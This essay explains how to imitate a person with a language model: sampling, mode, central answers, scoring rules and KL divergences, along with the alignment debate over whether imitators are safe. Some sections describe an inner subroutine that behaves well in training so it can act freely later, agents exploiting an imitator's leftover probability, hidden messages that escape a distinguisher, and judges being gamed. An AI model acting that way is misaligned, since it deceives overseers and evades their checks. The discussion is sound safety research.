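# Imitating a person: a distribution of plausible outputs or a single best guess

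## What an imitator of a person can aim at

An imitator is a model trained or prompted to produce what a particular person would produce in a given situation. Large language models have made imitators easy to build. A developer supplies a person's profile, interview transcript or past writing and asks the model to answer as that person. Firms already sell imitated survey respondents to market researchers. Social scientists build digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one real person they are meant to imitate. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a model answer surveys as each of them.

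A person could usually answer a question in more than one way. An imitator can therefore aim to vary its answers as the person would, to give the person's most likely answer, or to give the best answer the person could have produced. A system built for one of these aims can do badly on another.

The choice matters to some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. They would like to imitate researchers like themselves and have the imitations work on the alignment problem, because they reason that a good copy of a well-meaning person should be about as safe as the person. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this general approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. But a model that predicts what people write returns what they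 are likely to write, which may fall well short of the best they could write. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model continued with a statement that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of such a document. When they relabelled it as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced what at least looked like an attempt, though they could not tell whether it was the best attempt the model could make. Unlike a polling firm, which wants typical answers in the right proportions, an alignment team may need only one idea that works and can discard the rest.

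### A researcher with four approaches

To compare the targets, suppose a researcher, asked how to attack a problem, would propose approach A with probability 40%, B with 30%, C with 20% and D with 10%, and that these approaches are worth 2, 3, 1 and 10 on some scale of usefulness. A person's output distribution is the set of things they might produce in a situation, each with its probability. Here, the researcher's output distribution is the four approaches with their probabilities.

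A faithful draw is one output sampled from that distribution with the person's own probabilities. Its average worth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.9. The mode is the most probable output, A, which is worth 2. The best output is the most valuable one within the person's range, however rare. Here it is D, which is worth 10.

In this example, an imitator that always returned the mode would do worse than one that copied the researcher's variety, and both would fall far short of what D is worth. Which of the two imitators does better depends on the numbers. If A were worth 5 instead of 2, always returning the mode would yield 5, while copying the researcher's variety would yield only 4.1 on average. The example assumes that the most valuable approach is also the least likely one, and we would need evidence to know whether real research is like that.

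### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

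The program running the model still has to pick one token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. Under sampling, it lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so plain sampling produces whole answers in the proportions the model assigns to them.

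Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. (*The Token Not Taken* divides the scores by T instead, which gives the same result.) A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top option, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

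At a temperature of 0.5, each of the researcher's probabilities is squared, giving 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. After dividing by their sum, 0.30, D's probability is 3.3%, down from 10%.

| | A (worth 2) | B (worth 3) | C (worth 1) | D (worth 10) | Average worth of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| T = 0.5 | 53.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 2.4 |
| T = 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2.9 |
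| T = 2 | 32.5% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 16.3% | 3.4 |

At the lower setting, D turns up on average once in thirty draws instead of once in ten. Raising the temperature to 2 seems to help only because the table contains only approaches the researcher would propose. An actual model also spreads a little probability over a vast number of outputs the person would never produce, and raising the temperature makes those more likely too.

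The table also simplifies by applying temperature to whole approaches, while real systems apply it token by token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ. In their example, a two-token answer can be "ab", "ba" or "bb", with weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. Squaring the weights of whole answers favours starting with "a", by 0.16 to 0.125. Squaring token by token favours starting with "b", by 0.25 to 0.16, because the weights of the two "b" answers are added before squaring. A greedy decoder would also start with "b" and so never reach "ab", the most probable answer. Lowering the temperature therefore does not guarantee the mode, and it can favour an opening with many moderately likely continuations over an opening with one very likely continuation.

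### One recorded answer is one draw

The researcher's distribution is invented, but people do give different answers to the same question on different days. Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. In the dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which has more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, average consistency was 81.7% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

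Consistency varies with the kind of question. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran the interview-based simulations twice, so that each person's consistency could stand beside that of their imitator:

| | Person, two weeks apart | Imitator, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 80% | 96% |
| Personality questionnaire | 58% | 92% |
| Games played for money | 53% | 89% |

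Some of the change in people's answers comes from careless clicking or a real change of mind over the fortnight, rather than the kind of variety an output distribution represents. Park and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of instability. Still, survey researchers have long treated an answer as partly a matter of chance. In a 1992 model by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, a person answers by averaging over whatever considerations happen to come to mind. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, accordingly describe a human survey answer as "one noisy observation" of the attitude behind it.

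The record of what a person said is therefore only a sample from the target distribution. If the researcher in the example once proposed B, that shows B is possible, but not that B is the most likely approach or that an imitator proposing A is wrong. Two independent answers from this researcher would agree only 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01).

### The person's variation and the model's ignorance

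An imitator's answers can vary because the person's answers vary, or because the model lacks information about the person. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a teacher who can predict little about a new student at first. After seeing the student answer a very large number of questions, the teacher could predict future answers almost perfectly, and the remaining errors would come from the student's own inconsistency. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if more data would not.

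A single predicted probability does not separate randomness in the outcome from the model's lack of knowledge. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts heads with 50% probability. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, 50% is the right average but wrong for each coin.

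The best forecast of a single answer might likewise give approach D 10% for either of two reasons. This researcher might propose D one time in ten, or every researcher with this background might have one fixed favourite, which is D for one in ten of them. Ten faithful draws from the real person would contain D about once in the first case, and either all ten times or not at all in the second.

Johnson and colleagues separate the cases by training the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, then checking how far seeing one answer changes its prediction of the other. If the researcher proposes D one time in ten, a first answer of D leaves the prediction for the second at 10%. If each researcher has a fixed favourite, a first answer of D raises the prediction for the second to 100%. Multiplying the original probability by the rise gives 0 in the first case and 0.1 × 0.9 =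 0.09 in the second, and they prove that for a well-calibrated model this figure equals the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate. But the method needs independent pairs. Two experts can label the same picture without conferring, but one person asked the same question twice may remember the earlier answer and repeat it.

This distinction matters for every target. A model that lacks information about a researcher and samples from its own uncertainty is imitating a group of similar researchers. Its samples may look varied without matching the range of ideas any one person would produce. They may also include an idea D that this researcher would never have proposed. Someone who only wants a good idea may not care whose it is, but they can no longer say that the person they chose to imitate might have proposed it.

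### Three meanings of "best guess"

Even an imitator with a perfect output distribution must still decide what to return. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that report a probability for each survey option, notes that the analyst must still turn each respondent's distribution into one answer. People often call this taking the model's "best guess", which can mean the mode, the central answer or the best output.

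Forecasters met part of this problem long ago. Suppose someone asks the same researcher how many months the work will take, and the researcher would say 1 with probability 40%, 3 with 30%, 6 with 20% and 24 with 10%. The mode is 1, the median is 3 and the mean is 4.9, a figure the researcher would never give. Each is the right forecast under a different penalty for error. As *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) sets out, the mean is right when the penalty is the squared error and the median when it is the absolute error, so anyone who asks for a single number has to state which feature of the distribution, or which penalty, they have in mind. The mode is right when every miss gets the same penalty, however near it is. The Bank of England's inflation report in 2019 gave all three, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*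 (2021).

A central answer is the output closest on average to everything the person might say. The mean and the median are both examples. When outputs are not numbers, finding a central answer requires some measure of how alike two outputs are. Suppose B and C are close variants, 0.2 apart, and every other pair of approaches is 1 apart. The average distance to what the researcher might say is then 0.60 from A and 0.54 from B, so B is the central answer although A is the mode. Suchecki and Florès found something like central answers in practice, though for types of people rather than individuals. They built 14,000 imitated respondents from the profiles of real Europeans. One model's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer for people of the same profile, but only 0.28 with the answers of the person whose profile was used.

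The mode has a weakness of its own when the output is text, because it depends on which outputs count as the same. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. The most probable exact wording of an essay may therefore have a tiny probability and be little evidence of what the person usually argues. Grouping wordings by the idea they express helps, but someone has to decide which wordings express the same idea. If a stricter reader split approach A into two versions at 20% each, B would become the mode even though the researcher had not changed.

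Unlike the other two, the best output can't be identified from knowledge of the researcher's habits alone. Someone must also know how good each approach is. The usual way to look for the best output is best-of-n, drawing many outputs and keeping the one that a selector (a person, a model or a test) rates highest. Aiming for the best output also requires deciding how rare an output can be and still count as the researcher's own. D, which the researcher would produce one time in ten, clearly counts. An approach that the researcher would find once in ten thousand attempts is harder to classify, and an imitator's estimate of so small a probability probably reflects the model's errors more than the researcher's habits.

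## The case for matching the whole distribution

An imitator that returns only a mode, a central answer or a best output discards the rest of the researcher's output distribution. Supporters of matching the whole distribution argue that this loses information a user may need and gives up a safety property that only a faithful copy could have. A practical argument for their approach is that ordinary language-model training already aims at the whole distribution, because of how it scores predictions.

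### Scores that favour the true probabilities

Suppose an imitator states a probability for each of the researcher's four approaches, and the researcher then proposes one. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to that approach. The score is never positive, so people often flip its sign and call it log loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the loss is 0 if the imitator gave the approach 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

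The Brier score uses squares instead. As *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines it, it takes one minus the probability of what happened, squares that, and adds the squared probabilities of everything that did not happen. Lower is again better. Here is how three imitators of the researcher would do, with their probabilities listed in the order A, B, C, D:

| Imitator's probabilities | Top answer is right | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
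|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (the truth) | 40% | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 2.78 | 1.15 |
| 25% each (picks at random) | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The truthful imitator and the overconfident one both name A as their top answer, so only a measure such as log loss, which takes their probabilities into account, can distinguish them. The overconfident imitator's loss is almost zero when the researcher proposes A, but 4.61 nats in the other 60% of cases. On average, it does worse than an imitator that knows nothing about the researcher.

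A score is proper if no report does better on average than the true probabilities. The proof for the log score is short. Write p for the researcher's probabilities and q for the imitator's. On average, reporting q costs more than reporting p by

Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over the approaches. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q/p gives

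Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0.

The extra loss is the negative of the left-hand side, so it can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when q matches p. For the Brier score, the extra loss is the sum of squared differences between p and q, which is 0.45 for the overconfident imitator.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a developer rewarded the imitator with the probability it gave to what happened. Reporting the true probabilities would score 0.30 on average, while assigning A a probability of 1 would score 0.40, so training on this score would push the imitator towards the mode.

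Proper scores also encourage calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated imitator assigns answers a probability of 70%, the person gives those answers 70% of the time. The overconfident imitator assigns A 97%, but the person proposes A only 40% of the time. A calibrated imitator can still predict poorly. Suppose one researcher always proposes A and another always proposes B. An imitator that assigns each approach 50% for both researchers is calibrated across the pair, but it loses 0.69 nats on every answer. It would lose nothing if it distinguished the researchers and assigned 100% to the approach each one proposes.

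Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that training calibrates a language model about which token comes next, not about whether a statement is true. This is a serious defect for someone who wants facts, but it is the right aim for an imitator, because a researcher is sometimes wrong and a faithful copy should be wrong about as often and in the same ways. Later training on rewards tends to spoil even this next-token calibration.

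### What likelihood training minimizes

The log score requires only the probability of the essay the researcher wrote. The Brier score also requires the probability of every other essay the researcher might have written, and nobody can list them all. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that requires just the probability of the actual outcome, according to *Minimum scoring rule inference*. It also suits a model that writes one token at a time, because the log score of an essay is the sum of its tokens' log scores.

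Likelihood training adjusts a model to maximize its average log score on recorded text. The average log loss splits into two parts:

Σ p ln(1/q) = Σ p ln(1/p) + Σ p ln(p/q).

The term Σ p ln(1/p) is the entropy of the person's answers, which measures how unpredictable the person is. For the researcher it is 1.28 nats. The term Σ p ln(p/q) is the extra loss from the proof above, usually called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the overconfident imitator it is 1.50 nats. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the log loss only by lowering the forward KL divergence, which reaches zero only when the imitator matches the person's distribution exactly. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) pairs every scoring rule with an entropy and a divergence in this way. For the Brier score in the example, the entropy is 0.70 and the divergence is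 0.45.

A developer has only a sample of what the person did, not p itself. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-outcome example that if the rarer outcome never appears in the records, the likelihood-maximizing estimate of its probability is zero, and the forward KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Ten recorded answers from the researcher would contain no D 35% of the time. A neural network also learns from similar people and similar questions, so it would seldom give D a probability of exactly zero. But if the records contained no D, the probability it gave would come largely from other people.

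Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/p). Forward KL averages over what the person does, so it is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the person sometimes does. Reverse KL averages over what the imitator does, so it is infinite if the imitator sometimes does something the person never does.

| Imitator | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
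| The true probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| 97% on A, 1% on each other approach | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Always A | infinite | 0.92 |
| Faithful 90% of the time, otherwise an approach the researcher would never propose | 0.11 | infinite |

The imitator in the last row is the best of the flawed ones by the standard of likelihood training. A developer who trains this way gets an imitator that keeps rare approaches such as D, but has to tolerate some outputs that the researcher would not produce.

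Robotics researchers have disputed whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. Behavioural cloning, which trains a robot to predict a demonstrator's actions, minimizes forward KL. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues for reverse KL when demonstrators do the same task in several ways, because a model trained to cover them all can produce actions that fall in between. For example, if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that can represent only a single-peaked distribution of steering angles will centre it on steering straight at the obstacle. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) likewise hypothesizes that imitating only a few of the demonstrator's ways works better, especially when data are scarce. This is less of a problem for a language model, which can give "left" and "right" about 50%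 each and "straight ahead" almost nothing.

### Deriving the other targets

The decision argument for matching the whole distribution is that it can be used for any purpose, including ones nobody had in mind when the imitator was built. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, supports this argument with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" knows the true distribution for each day and always reports its mean. An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. A fourth forecaster knows the same distribution as the statistician but is also told the error measure in advance, and reports the number that minimizes the expected error.

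| Average error | Squared | Absolute | Relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Same distribution, answer fitted to the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses to the pessimist on absolute error and to the optimist on relative error, despite knowing far more than either. The fourth forecaster wins or ties on every measure without knowing anything more about the asset.

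Nobody can recover the distribution from its mode, because A is the mode both for a researcher who proposes it 40% of the time and for one who always proposes it. If a user later discovers that approach C was worth 20 all along, an imitator that kept the distribution still offers C one time in five, while one that kept only the mode never offers it.

With text, a user can derive the other targets by sampling. The most frequent idea among many draws estimates the mode. For a central answer, Aboulalaâ describes minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many answers and keeps the candidate most similar on average to the rest. For the best output, the user can run best-of-n with a selector. To have a 90% chance of seeing D at least once, the user needs 22 draws from the true probabilities, or 230 from the overconfident imitator.

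A theorem by Chen and colleagues supports this last comparison. They consider the share of outputs drawn from the target distribution that the model makes at least N times too rare. For the overconfident imitator and N = 20, this share is 50%, because the imitator makes B thirty times too rare and C twenty times. They prove that best-of-n with about N draws succeeds when the share is small and fails otherwise. They also prove that likelihood training tends to shrink the share, even where the forward KL divergence stays large. These results assume that the training data contain good outputs at a reasonable rate.

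Their experiments give less support to the view that one good score serves every purpose. On a graph reasoning task, the forward KL divergence kept improving during training while the share of badly neglected outputs sometimes grew. As a result, the version of the model with the lowest divergence did not give the best results for best-of-n with many draws. An average over everything a person says can improve while the rare outputs get worse, and those are the outputs that matter to someone looking for D. The derivation works perfectly when the distribution is perfect, but an imperfect distribution may suit some targets much better than others.

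### Whether a faithful copy would be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI imitating people would be a very bad imitation if it took control of humanity and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so such an imitator would be easy to tell apart from any person. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they argue, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain carefully how training would fail to prevent this behavior.

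Cohen and Hutter answer six such explanations, most of which involve a goal-seeking subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its outputs. According to one, an imitator might learn "accomplish this as well as possible" instead of "accomplish this as a person would", because the first idea is simpler, and then plan without human limits. They reply that an imitator has to fit all its records of human behaviour, and none of them shows anyone taking over the world to be sure of finishing a task. According to another, the subroutine imitates well during training so that it can act freely later. They reply that its only work during training would then be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. Something inert could do that, so further training should replace the subroutine with something useful. They admit that this last argument is not conclusive.

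The protection the general argument gives depends on which direction of KL divergence is small. An imitator that behaves as the person would 99% of the time, and otherwise does something the person never would, has a forward KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, which likelihood training might never correct. Over a thousand outputs, though, that imitator is almost certain to act out of character at least once.

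Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a small forward KL divergence is all a developer can count on from a trained imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out some acts the person would never choose, so it has to give them some probability. The danger grows when something else exploits that probability, such as an agent trained to earn rewards with a penalty for straying from the imitator. The paper proves that, after some simple but unprecedented event, such an agent can earn close to the maximum reward for a small penalty, because the imitator then rules out so little. When the team tried this with an existing language model, the agent did exploit the probability the model left on simple behaviours, with results the team calls bad but not catastrophic.

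Best-of-n could run into the same problem, so an imitator that is safe enough to sample from once may not be safe when a selector picks from many samples. If one output in a hundred is something the researcher would never produce, and the selector ranks such outputs highest, best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed to avoid doing things the person would be very unlikely to do. It keeps a set of models of the person that fit the record well, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives. It therefore takes an action on its own only if every model gives that action some probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the real person to act instead. The paper proves that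 events very unlikely under the person stay unlikely under the imitator, and that requests for help become rarer over time.

In the paper's toy example, success depends on variety. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom wants a particular mix from night to night and quits if the mix is clearly wrong. For one recommendation, the models' estimates ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. However, the guarantee requires a person to stay available. It also requires the true description of that person to be among the models considered, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic.

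### Training against a judge or on log probability

Adversarial training is an alternative to likelihood training for pursuing indistinguishability. Jessica Taylor compares the two in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In adversarial training, one model, the imitator, produces answers, and a second model, the distinguisher, is trained to distinguish them from a person's. The imitator is rewarded when the distinguisher mistakes its answers for a person's.

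Adversarial training makes some failures obvious. If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher only has to check the grid. Log probability is worse at revealing failures because the developer doesn't know the person's entropy. A log loss of 2.78 nats could come from a bad imitator of a fairly predictable person or from a perfect imitator of an erratic one. Taylor also notes that a model that can imitate someone efficiently may not be able to efficiently assign a probability to what that person said.

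But a distinguisher can penalize only the differences it detects. Taylor imagines an imitator whose photographs of cat drawings contain hidden messages. If the distinguisher cannot find the messages, the imitator gets full marks. Under log probability, an imitator that produced only such photographs would score very poorly, because it would give almost no probability to the person's real ones. If it hid messages in only one photograph in a hundred, it would again lose just 0.01 nats, so log probability protects against wholesale substitution but not against rare lapses.

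Recent systems use language models as the distinguisher. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the judge sees a user's history and two replies, one from the user and one from the imitator, and rates on a scale from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the user's. The paper caps the reward at 5, because an imitator whose reply seems much more human than the user's is probably exploiting the judge. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) replaces the person with a stronger language model and rewards a weaker model according to the probability the stronger model assigns to the output having come from a model like itself.

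Such rewards do not automatically preserve variety. Suppose an imitator of the researcher always proposes A. A judge that had learned this pattern could identify the source of a single answer 80% of the time by attributing every A to the imitator and every other answer to the researcher. But a judge trained only on the researcher's answers would rate A as fully plausible every time. Adversarial training matches the distribution only if the judge takes into account how often the imitator gives each answer, as well as whether each answer is plausible.

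### A robot that cannot match the person

The arguments so far assume that a close match is possible. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a realistic imitator will be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain, because machines and people have different abilities. He grants the appeal of a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do," and he thinks a person's limited ability is a manageable problem, since the system could imitate a person who has AI assistance.

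In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Its available policies differ only in how often it knocks the blocks over instead of stacking them slowly.

Forward KL is infinite for all of these policies, because the person stacks fast 95% of the time and every policy gives fast stacking a probability of zero, so it can't be used to rank them. Reverse KL is infinite for any policy that includes slow stacking, because the person never stacks slowly. For a policy that always fails, it is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the best imitation by this measure is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time.

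Christiano says that this robot minimizes the KL divergence, but this is true only of the reverse KL divergence. Likelihood training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which would be finite if the robot had some tiny fixed chance of stacking fast. It would then favour failure too. Always failing would give a divergence about 0.15 nats lower than failing 5% of the time and otherwise stacking slowly, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly.

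A distinguisher would not help either. From a single trial, the best possible one can tell each of those robots from the person with the same 97.5% accuracy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* identifies as the target of a leading adversarial method, is lower for the robot that always fails (0.59 nats) than for the one that stacks the blocks slowly (0.66 nats). Yet the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though they never do so themselves.

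Christiano's fallback is to maximize an objective instead of matching the distribution. A developer could infer what the person is trying to achieve and have the robot pursue it, or train the robot to please a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considered this sensible, and the only response that researchers understood well at the time. But the safety argument for imitation no longer applies under this approach, and he still wanted to avoid some of the problems of maximization.

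Michael Cohen has replied that good sequence prediction is already enough. He argues that a predictor with too little data or a poor method may fail as the robot does, but with enough data and a good method it will learn everything the person does that it is able to learn. In his view, wanting more than that is simply wishing for a capable system that is also safe, and people should prefer such a system to imitation if someone can show that it is safe. This is a fair defence of imitation's safety, but it doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the robot cannot learn to stack fast however much data it has.

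A language model has one advantage over the robot, since it can type anything a researcher can. But it could have trouble finding the right thing to type. Suppose a researcher usually sees the key step of a proof at once, while the model could reach it only through a long calculation. Likelihood training would spread the model's probability over short steps that look like the researcher's, many of them wrong. It would give almost none to the long calculation, because this researcher never writes one.

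### Meeting halfway

For such cases, Christiano proposes that the person also imitate the AI. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game in which Eva, an AI system, tries to tell the outputs of Hugh, a human, from those of Arthur, the AI system in training. Arthur's training rewards it for passing as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the blocks example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy him. In the other example, the researcher would write out the long calculation.

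The game can teach Arthur only tasks that he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva cannot tell apart, which Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities. That may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. Eva also has to be about as capable as Arthur for the training to work, and Hugh has to understand her judgments well enough to adjust to them. Because this takes a lot of human effort, Christiano suggests that a person should step in on only some decisions once Arthur is working.

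In exchange, the scheme keeps much of the safety argument. No one trains Arthur to bring about results in the world, and only Hugh thinks about how to do the task. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic act, she can take it as a sign that Arthur produced it, so Arthur does better by avoiding such acts.

Cohen suspected that Christiano's scheme gets the worst of both worlds, or at least does no better than ordinary imitation. That seems right when the model can already match the person, because Hugh then has no reason to change how he works. It is too harsh for the block-stacking example, where ordinary imitation produces a robot that always fails and the scheme produces one that stacks the blocks. But in that example, Arthur no longer learns the distribution Hugh would produce if left to himself. A developer who used the scheme on a researcher would get a copy of how that researcher works when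 trying to be easy to copy, and the copy might lack the sudden, hard-to-explain ideas that made the researcher worth imitating.

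## The case for the single most likely answer

Many users of an imitator want to know what the person would say, and they can act on only one answer. A student who asks an imitated supervisor whether to run an experiment needs a yes or a no. Gneiting holds that forecasts ought to be probabilistic, but accepts that decisions, markets and reporting rules often require a single value. Users who need one answer will judge an imitator by how often its answer matches the person's, and by that standard the most likely answer is the best output.

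### Being right most often

Zero-one loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for any wrong answer, however close. If the person would give a certain answer with probability p, an imitator that returns it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it should return the answer with the largest p. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove this as the simplest case of a more general rule. In the four-approach example, an imitator that always answers A matches the researcher 40% of the time, and no other strategy does better.

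A faithful draw is right only 30% of the time, which is also how often two independent answers from the researcher agree. In general this rate is the sum of the squared probabilities. Since no probability exceeds the largest one, written p_max,

Σ p² ≤ p_max Σ p = p_max,

so a faithful draw can never beat the mode. The two tie only when the person is equally likely to give every answer they ever give. The gap can be wide. For a researcher who gives one answer half the time and a new one on every other occasion, the mode is right 50% of the time and a faithful draw about 25%.

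An imitator that always says A even predicts the researcher better than the researcher's own earlier answer does. But p_max² is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so p_max is at most the square root of that sum. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers on the General Social Survey. If their two answers to each question were independent draws, a perfect imitator that always returned the mode would match them between 79.5% and 89.2% of the time.

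The most likely output can also leave out a person's accidental mistakes. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a writer of 100-word stories who misspells each word with probability 1/10. A story sampled from this writer's distribution contains ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives the probability of no misspellings as 10^−100, but that is the probability of misspelling every word.) Yet the most likely story has no misspellings, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word. People who lower the temperature to remove errors rely on the same reasoning.

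### Numerical answers

A similar result holds when the answers are numbers. Suppose the researcher rates many proposals and each rating is Y = M + E, where M is the average rating the researcher would give that proposal and E is the chance variation on the day, which averages zero for every proposal. Let r be the share of the variance in ratings that comes from M and is therefore predictable.

A perfect central answer reports M. Its covariance with the researcher's rating is Var(M), so the correlation is

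Var(M) / √(Var(M) Var(Y)) = √(Var(M) / Var(Y)) = √r.

A faithful draw is M + E′, where E′ has the same variance as E but is independent of it. Its covariance with Y is still Var(M), but its variance equals Var(Y), so the correlation is Var(M) / Var(Y) = r.

The same difference appears in the squared error. The central answer misses by E, so its average squared error is (1 − r) Var(Y). The draw misses by E − E′, so its average squared error is twice as large.

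| Predictable share r | Correlation, central answer | Correlation, faithful draw | Squared error, central answer | Squared error, faithful draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The squared errors are in units of the variance of the researcher's ratings. An imitator that ignored the proposals and always gave the researcher's average rating would have an error of 1.00. When r is below one half, a perfect faithful imitator has a larger error than that, even though it has learned everything there is to learn about the researcher. Published scores for digital twins are therefore hard to compare unless the twins all aim to produce the same thing, whether a distribution of plausible outputs or a single best guess.

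The central answer has a higher correlation because it varies less than the person's own answers. Its standard deviation is √r times the researcher's, or 70% of it when r is 0.49. This is harmless for predicting the most likely rating of one proposal, but misleading for estimating how often the researcher gives very high or very low ratings. The mode has the same weakness. If a hundred researchers each had the probabilities in the example, a hundred imitators returning the mode would all propose A, although only about forty of the researchers would. The case for a single answer is strongest when users ask about one person and one question at a time.

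### When the most probable text is empty

The mode is easy to find among four approaches but much harder to find among all possible essays. Machine-translation researchers found that looking for it can turn out very badly. Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds several translations word by word and keeps only the most probable few at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. Adding a word always lowers a text's probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one.

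They ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search scored 30.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search had failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its good score depended on those failures. Empty translations became more common as sentences got longer, until the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. A larger and better model reduced the overall share of empty translations to 25.8%.

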